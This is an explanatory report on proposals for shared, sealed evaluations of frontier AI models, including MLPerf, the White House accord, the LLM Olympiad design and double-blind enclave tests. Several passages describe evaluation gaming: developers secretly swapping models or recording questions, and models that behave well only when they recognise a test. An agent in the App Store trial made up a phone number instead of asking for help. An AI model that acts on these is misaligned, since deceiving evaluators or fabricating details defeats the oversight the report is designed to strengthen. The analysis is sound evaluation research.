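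Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, whereas the 2005 challenge required only a technical paper. Four of the seven finalists had released their code when DARPA announced the results, and the others were to follow. All seven had already received $2 million, which must have made the rule easier to accept.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied models and credits for using them, and Microsoft also gave support, but none of them entered. The teams could combine models from different companies, so it is hard to tell from the scores whose model was best. The suppliers got publicity and possibly customers, with no risk of finishing last. The open-source rule covered the teams' code but not the companies' models, so the contest is weak evidence that a frontier developer would accept such a rule. It does suggest that developers will readily help with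 a contest that doesn't rank them.

### MLPerf and its jointly agreed rules

MLPerf measures how fast computers can train or run AI models. Engineers and researchers from companies such as Google and Baidu and from several American universities started it in 2018, and an industry association called MLCommons now manages it. Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD have all submitted results. In the main division, a round works roughly like this:

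1. The members agree on the tasks, the data and the quality that a model has to reach.
2. Each company runs the test on its own machines. For training, it has to repeat the run several times, drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest.
3. Everyone submits results and code by the same deadline.
4. The companies inspect one another's submissions in private and can object to anything that seems to break the rules.
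5. MLCommons publishes all the remaining results on the same day.

Averaging makes luck matter less, because a company can't publish only its fastest run. The private inspection also makes good use of rivalry, since Nvidia's engineers know better than almost anyone how a competitor might cheat and have a strong incentive to look for it.

Companies that enter MLPerf can still skip tasks that don't suit their machines and withdraw a disappointing result before publication. A separate open division lets them change the model, which encourages new methods but makes the results harder to compare. MLCommons gives no overall score, so several companies can each advertise a win.

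The tasks are public, which does little harm in a test of speed, because a company that tunes its software for a known task still has to do the computing. But in a test of what a model knows or will refuse to do, the answers can leak. MLCommons dealt with this in AILuminate, a safety test it launched in December 2024 with about 24,000 prompts on 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and child abuse. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official scoring.

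AILuminate is probably the closest example of a shared evaluation of safety. It applied the same rules to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and published a grade for each. The grades were broad. At the launch, models from Anthropic got "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o got "good" and no model got the top grade. Broad grades discourage companies from fighting over tiny differences. But the test mostly checks single answers to single prompts, so it would miss an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers while working on a task.

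### What outside testers add

Outside testers can compare rival companies' models without any agreement between the companies. METR gives much the same set of tasks to public models from several developers and publishes the length of the tasks each can complete. The companies don't choose the tasks, and they can't keep the scores secret.

In December 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes published their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1, which compared it with other models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking exercises, and the best of the other models solved 35%. This came close to a shared evaluation, although only OpenAI submitted a new model.

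Assessments that need confidential information usually cover only one company. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic assessed whether its deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not zero. METR reviewed the argument, and Anthropic published the review with the report. Readers learn a lot about Anthropic but can't tell whether OpenAI's models are safer.

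Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A sealed exam would have the same problem, because each round would need new tasks, and the models taking it would be stronger than any the tasks had been tried on.

President Trump ordered a US government framework for voluntary reviews of advanced AI models in June 2026, and officials finished it by August 1. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. Companies that were not briefed on it would have had to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms, whereas the teams in DARPA's 2005 race knew the rules long beforehand.

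### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a short agreement with President Trump on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
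2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

None of the four layers includes a common test or requires a company to publish its results. The reports go to the board. Finding that a company follows its own rules perfectly shows little about how it compares with a rival whose rules are stricter. Two companies could both pass their audits even if one company's model were ten times as likely to misbehave as the other's.

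The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

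All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The companies' record on an earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used companies' disclosures to score them on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. Some companies may have kept promises without disclosing it, but that would also be a problem, because outsiders can't rely on promises they can't check.

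The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the question is fair because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If all six companies used the same tests, a lenient auditor would have less room for judgement.

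The accord could still lead to a shared evaluation, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could include a common test. According to the text, the government might eventually turn the measures into law.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, so those who meet to set standards have to be careful. This became a practical concern on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

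Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They argue that the public replies amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

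Amodei had seen the problem coming. The essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption. The request met a good deal of resistance in Washington:

- Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt in the Senate to create an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.
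- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought as a broad one covering a coordinated slowdown, which is more than Amodei's essay had asked for.

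Some specialists also doubt that an antitrust exemption is needed. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It offered them two positions, one of which was that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles are enough to identify genuine cooperation on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too see a way to organise safety talks without one.

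One existing route is a 1984 law on joint research, since amended, which also covers some joint testing. The loser of a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage, but companies that notify the government of a joint project can limit what they would owe over it to the actual damage. For $100 million of harm, they would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Courts also have to weigh such a project's benefits against its harm to competition.

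A shared evaluation seems much safer legally than a joint slowdown. Companies that take the same test can still release what they like when they like, and customers get better information. Competitors have written common rules for the MLPerf benchmarks since 2018. The legal risk would rise if companies used the test to restrain one another, for example by agreeing that nobody may release a model that fails. Companies could also use private meetings about the test to exchange release dates or the abilities of unreleased models.

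An independent organiser could reduce these risks by dealing with each company separately, keeping its unreleased information from the others and publishing every result at the same time. If it had the legal power, a government organiser could also decide for itself what happens to a model that fails. Ferguson attended the accord's December meeting as a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, but a regulator's presence does not by itself make an agreement among competitors legal.

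## Proposals for a sealed common exam for AI models

No test that frontier developers have shared has yet combined secret tasks, fixed entries and an independent organiser who runs every model and then publishes the tasks. The closest design to the 2005 race is the "LLM Olympiad", which Cruz and Aji proposed in March 2026. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Cruz and Aji have not yet tested the design, so the case for it is based on the faults of existing tests.

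### The five steps of the LLM Olympiad

1. The organisers publish the rules. Cruz and Aji's sample rules allow 12,000 characters of input, 1,000 characters of output and 30 seconds per question. The rules also fix how to combine the scores, so nobody can pick a formula afterwards that favours one model.
2. They keep the tasks secret, including what kind of tasks they are. This prevents contamination, and it stops developers from training a model for one known type of question. The organisers also publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
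3. Developers fix their entries before anyone reveals a task. Each gets one attempt, which prevents selective disclosure.
4. The organisers run every entry with the same software. Otherwise a difference in set-up can look like a difference between models, as with the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.
5. After scoring, they publish the tasks, the marking code and the results, which lets outsiders find mistakes that a hidden test would conceal.

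A developer could still build 27 versions and enter the best one, but it would have to use other tests to choose, so luck on those tests wouldn't inflate its exam score.

The last step has a drawback, because the published tasks can end up in the training data of later models. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) considers the sealed exam for a contest in its own field and describes accepting this risk as a deliberate trade-off so that people can check the results.

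A first round would take roughly 15 to 22 weeks under Cruz and Aji's timetable. The organisers would seal the tasks before a call for entries lasting four to six weeks, so a leak in that time would let a developer train on the questions. They could freeze the entries first and write the tasks afterwards, but then the models would be months old by exam day.

### An imagined round with three developers

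Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, enter the exam. Ash and Birch publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so the organisers can run copies on their own machines. Cedar only offers access to its model through its own servers. It gives the organisers a version number and promises not to change the model during the two-week exam.

The organisers have sealed five tasks with 400 questions each. During marking they find that their program rejects some correct answers written in an unusual format. They announce the mistake, correct the program and run all three entries again, as the rules require. Then they publish these results:

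| Task | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting facts from reports | 82% | 78% | 84% |
| Answering only from given evidence | 55% | 66% | 70% |
| Planning a schedule | 48% | 50% | 57% |
| Finding errors in code | 71% | 60% | 69% |
| Following reworded instructions | 64% | 61% | 75% |
| Average | 64% | 63% | 71% |

Ash beats Birch by a point, a margin that could easily be due to chance with 2,000 questions. Without the coding task, Birch would have beaten Ash by 63.75% to 62.25%. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the result of a small exam can depend on which abilities the organisers happened to include, and they recommend reporting the results mainly task by task.

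Cedar has the best average, but Cruz and Aji would list it in a separate ranking, because the organisers can't be sure what ran on its servers. This is a serious weakness of the design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the weights of their leading models private, so the exam would give its least certain results for the companies people most want to compare.

### Swapping the model and recording the tasks

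Cedar could cheat by answering some questions with a better model than the one it entered. If the entered model would score 66% and a slower, more expensive one would score 80%, Cedar could reach 71% by sending about 36% of the questions to the slower model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies the commercial version of this problem, where a company secretly serves customers a different model from the one they pay for. A dishonest company can mix answers from both models, or recognise test questions and treat them differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect a swap from the text of the answers alone, and treats small shares of swapped answers as the hard case. Honest companies also run the same model in different ways, so a detector must not mistake those differences for a swap. The paper accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 10% for each honest service, which seems too high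 for disqualifying anyone from an exam.

Cruz and Aji suggest asking a few questions twice to see whether the answers change. If Cedar chose a model at random each time, different models would answer the two copies about 46% of the time. But Cedar could hide the swap from this test by sending both copies to the same model.

A better check might be for the organisers to buy access to Cedar's model as an ordinary customer, without telling Cedar, and ask it some questions they had held back. If the model did much worse than in the exam, Cedar would need to explain the difference. This works only for models already on sale.

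Cedar's servers also receive every question, so Cedar could record them. That does little damage if the organisers publish the questions a few weeks later anyway. It matters more when they have to rerun the exam after a marking error, because Cedar may have worked out the answers by then. In this imagined round, marking the original answers again would have been safer. Recording would also spoil any questions the organisers wanted to keep for another year, as Cruz and Aji propose doing with a small stock.

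### Keeping the model and the test secret from each other

Cedar doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the organisers don't want to hand over their questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of private models has to protect both sides. The Double-Blind Evaluation framework, by Trask and colleagues, tries to do this with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. If Cedar took its exam this way, the process would be roughly as follows:

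1. Cedar and the organisers agree on the software and start the enclave. Each side checks the signed fingerprint before sending anything.
2. Cedar sends its weights and the code that runs the model, and the organisers send the questions and their own code, all encrypted.
3. Either side can black out parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
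4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the exam, releases the results they agreed on and shuts down.

On August 27, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's trial of double-blind evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent organisation, tested the model on prompts from AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

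In 2024, an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so it had no secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the new trial as the first to protect both a company's private model and an evaluator's private test. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that managed both trials.

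Trask and colleagues did not publish Gemini's scores, so the trial is evidence that the method can work in practice, but not evidence of how safe the model is. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed. The main burden was on people's time, because lawyers had to draw up agreements and each side had to review the other's code.

The protection also had gaps. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and the team decided that replacing it would be too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service signed and checked the report on what software was running. The method assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together to cheat, but in this trial the cloud company was also the company being tested. An exam organiser should avoid this arrangement by renting machines from a company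 with no entry of its own, although several of the big cloud companies have invested in AI developers.

The trial used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines working together. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so an exam would need a rule for entrants who stop it partway through when the results look bad. The organisers would also want Cedar to publish a fingerprint of its weights when it locked its entry, though this would not prove that Cedar sold the same model to its customers.

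Enclaves are most useful for questions that nobody should publish, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A sealed exam with such questions would have to be less open. Cioppa and colleagues suggest running two streams in parallel, one whose answers become public after the contest and one whose data stay secret permanently. The secret stream gives more trustworthy scores for decisions such as government purchases, but independent researchers can't verify them.

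### Real-world trials judged in depth

An exam of short questions may miss much of what matters about AI agents, which work on their own for hours or days. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for giving an agent one long, messy task in the real world, then closely studying what it did. They think that benchmarks can exaggerate ability, because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for. Benchmarks can also understate ability when an agent fails for an irrelevant reason, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA.

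In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

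The agent would have earned full marks on a test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app, but the logs contained details that such a score would have left out. When it had to enter a phone number on Apple's form, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. Without being told to, it also found a cheaper way to check for a reply, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

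But Kapoor and colleagues say that such trials can't cleanly rank models. If an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time each try it once, there is a 34% chance that they get the same result and a 3% chance that only the worse one succeeds. For agents of more similar ability, a single trial would give almost no evidence of which was better.

Repeating the trial ten times for each of three developers would cost about $30,000 at the same price, a small sum for a large organisation. Keeping the conditions the same would be harder. Apple's reviewers might be stricter one week than the next, and a later agent might find an account of an earlier trial online. Helpers also have to decide when to step in, which affects how independent an agent looks.

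The desert race was informative even though it couldn't reliably rank its leaders. An AI exam could include one or two long real-world tasks and publish the logs without using those tasks to rank anyone. Similarly, Cruz and Aji would keep AI systems that use tools out of the main ranking in the first year and report their results separately.

### Competing on safety

The exam described so far could test any subject. *Race to the Top* (Duan, 2022) argues that creating AI safety benchmarks should be a high priority. They would show whether the field was making progress, give researchers a professional reason to work on safety, and give auditors and regulators something to measure. Companies already compete for the best scores in coding and mathematics. If a good safety score brought similar prestige, the same rivalry could push them to make their models safer.

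Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks that competition already does some of what a safety benchmark would do, because companies under pressure to release new models have strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model ignoring instructions, but less so for rare and dangerous behaviour, which most customers will never see. A safety benchmark would add the most for that behaviour, since the market gives companies little reason to fix it.

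The obvious objection is that companies would try to raise their scores instead of making their models safer. For example, if models were ranked on how often they refuse dangerous requests, a model that also refused harmless ones could still rank highly. The organisers can fix that by including harmless requests, but other faults are harder to fix. Kapoor and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. They were willing to tell their own agent about the test because an agent that gets an app published has shown the ability to do so, even if it knows it is being tested. Good behaviour in an exam is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently elsewhere.

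Choosing models by their exam results could increase the share that behave well only when they recognise a test. Imagine that a developer trains 100 versions of a model. Sixty misbehave openly, 30 always behave well, and 10 behave well only when they recognise a test. If the developer keeps the 40 that do well in the exam, a quarter of them are deceptive, up from a tenth of the original 100. The exam still helped by removing the 60 that misbehaved openly, but the developer would be wrong to call the remaining 40 safe.

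Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent developers from training models on particular questions, but it doesn't help when a model can tell it is being tested. The long trials may work better against such a model, since real work is harder to distinguish from a test. Reporting narrow results, such as how often a model gave usable advice on making weapons, would also help, because a single "safety" score can lead people to read too much into it.

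### A pass mark or a ranking

A safety test can be a condition of entry, as DARPA's emergency stop was in 2005. The organisers would score a model's abilities only if it passed, and would give no extra credit for passing by a wide margin.

A pass mark suits rare failures better than a ranking does. Consider a test of 1,000 dangerous requests, and two equally safe models that each give a harmful answer 0.5% of the time. Each should fail about five times, but about a quarter of the time their totals will differ by four or more through chance alone. A ranking might then show one model with three failures and the other with seven, making the second look more than twice as dangerous. With a pass mark of at most 10 failures, each model has a 99% chance of passing.

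The pass mark is unreliable for models close to the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5%, against a limit of 1%, would still pass about 12% of the time. If its developer could take three versions of the test with new questions and keep the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 31%. The rule of one attempt per round is therefore as important here as in a contest for first place.

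With a pass mark, as with the emergency stop, entrants would have no competitive reason to do more than pass, and they may press the organisers to set the mark low. A ranking keeps developers competing, but much of their effort goes into raising the score. For safety, a pass mark seems the better compromise, provided that the organisers also publish the number of failures and the margin of error. Raising the standard every year or so would keep some pressure on developers to improve.

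A pass mark for entering the exam also differs from one for selling a model, because an organiser can refuse to score a model without stopping anyone from releasing it. A minimum standard for selling models should come from a government, since an agreement among the companies could violate antitrust law.

### Who would set the tasks and pay for them

Cruz and Aji would collect tasks through an open call and bar task writers from entering models in the same round. Separate groups would make the rules, choose the tasks, run the exam and write the report, so that no group controlled the whole process. Task writers would get public credit, but they would have to keep good work secret for months without knowing whether the organisers would use it.

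Many of the people best able to write hard questions work for AI developers or advise them. The natural way to check whether a question is too easy is also a problem, because trying it on a leading model would send it to one of the entrants. The writers could instead use models that run on their own computers, but if those were weaker, the writers might misjudge the difficulty and produce an exam on which every leading model scored close to 100%.

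Government institutes could set some of the tasks, particularly those that involve dangerous knowledge. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already gives shared guidance on tests that computers mark automatically, often using another AI model. Cruz and Aji would not let an AI marker have the final say, and the organisers should be especially careful if the marker came from an entrant.

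New questions would probably be the largest regular expense. If each cost $300 to write and check, 2,000 would cost $600,000 a round, a small fraction of what DARPA spent running its race. Charities have paid for similar work. Coefficient Giving has supported OpenMined's secure testing software for several years, and the Center for AI Safety offered up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas, according to a comment on the forum version of *Race to the Top*.

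The developers could easily afford to fund the exam, but the dispute over FrontierMath shows the danger of letting one company pay for the questions. Equal fees paid into a common fund would be safer, as long as no contributor got early access to the questions. Public money would be better still, since a developer can't threaten to withdraw it.

### Why a leading company might decline

A voluntary exam may not attract many entrants. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which five organisations entered seven AI applications. Those entries were enough to try out the method but far too few to compare the whole industry.

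The leading company has the least to gain from entering. If customers already believe that its model is the best, winning might bring it only $5 million in extra sales, while coming second might cost it $50 million. With a 25% chance of losing through bad luck, its expected loss from entering would be about $8.75 million. If the exam had four times as many questions and the chance of an unlucky loss fell to 10%, the expected loss would be only $0.5 million. A challenger with the opposite stakes would gain as much as the leader lost, so it would be keen to enter. A more accurate exam would therefore be easier to sell to the leader, but accuracy alone might not be enough, because the leader would still expect a small loss in this example.

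A leading developer might have other reasons to stay out of the exam. Fixing an entry in advance could reveal the timing of an unreleased model. A cautious model might also lose marks for refusing to answer. Cruz and Aji propose that developers describe their refusal policies when they enter, which would help explain a low score but wouldn't raise it.

A company that stayed out of the exam could still be compared with others, because the organisers could test any model on sale, as METR does. But a company can forbid some kinds of testing in its terms of service, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside testers legal protection. The organisers would also have no promise from the company that the model would stay the same during the exam.

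Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make results useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access. Governments could require that access to include a common exam, at least for companies that want to sell to them. Most businesses buying AI today rely on public benchmarks or the sellers' own scores, according to Cioppa and colleagues, who consider this arrangement the most open to gaming. If large buyers asked for a sealed exam result instead, a leading company would have to weigh the risk of an embarrassing score against losing those sales.
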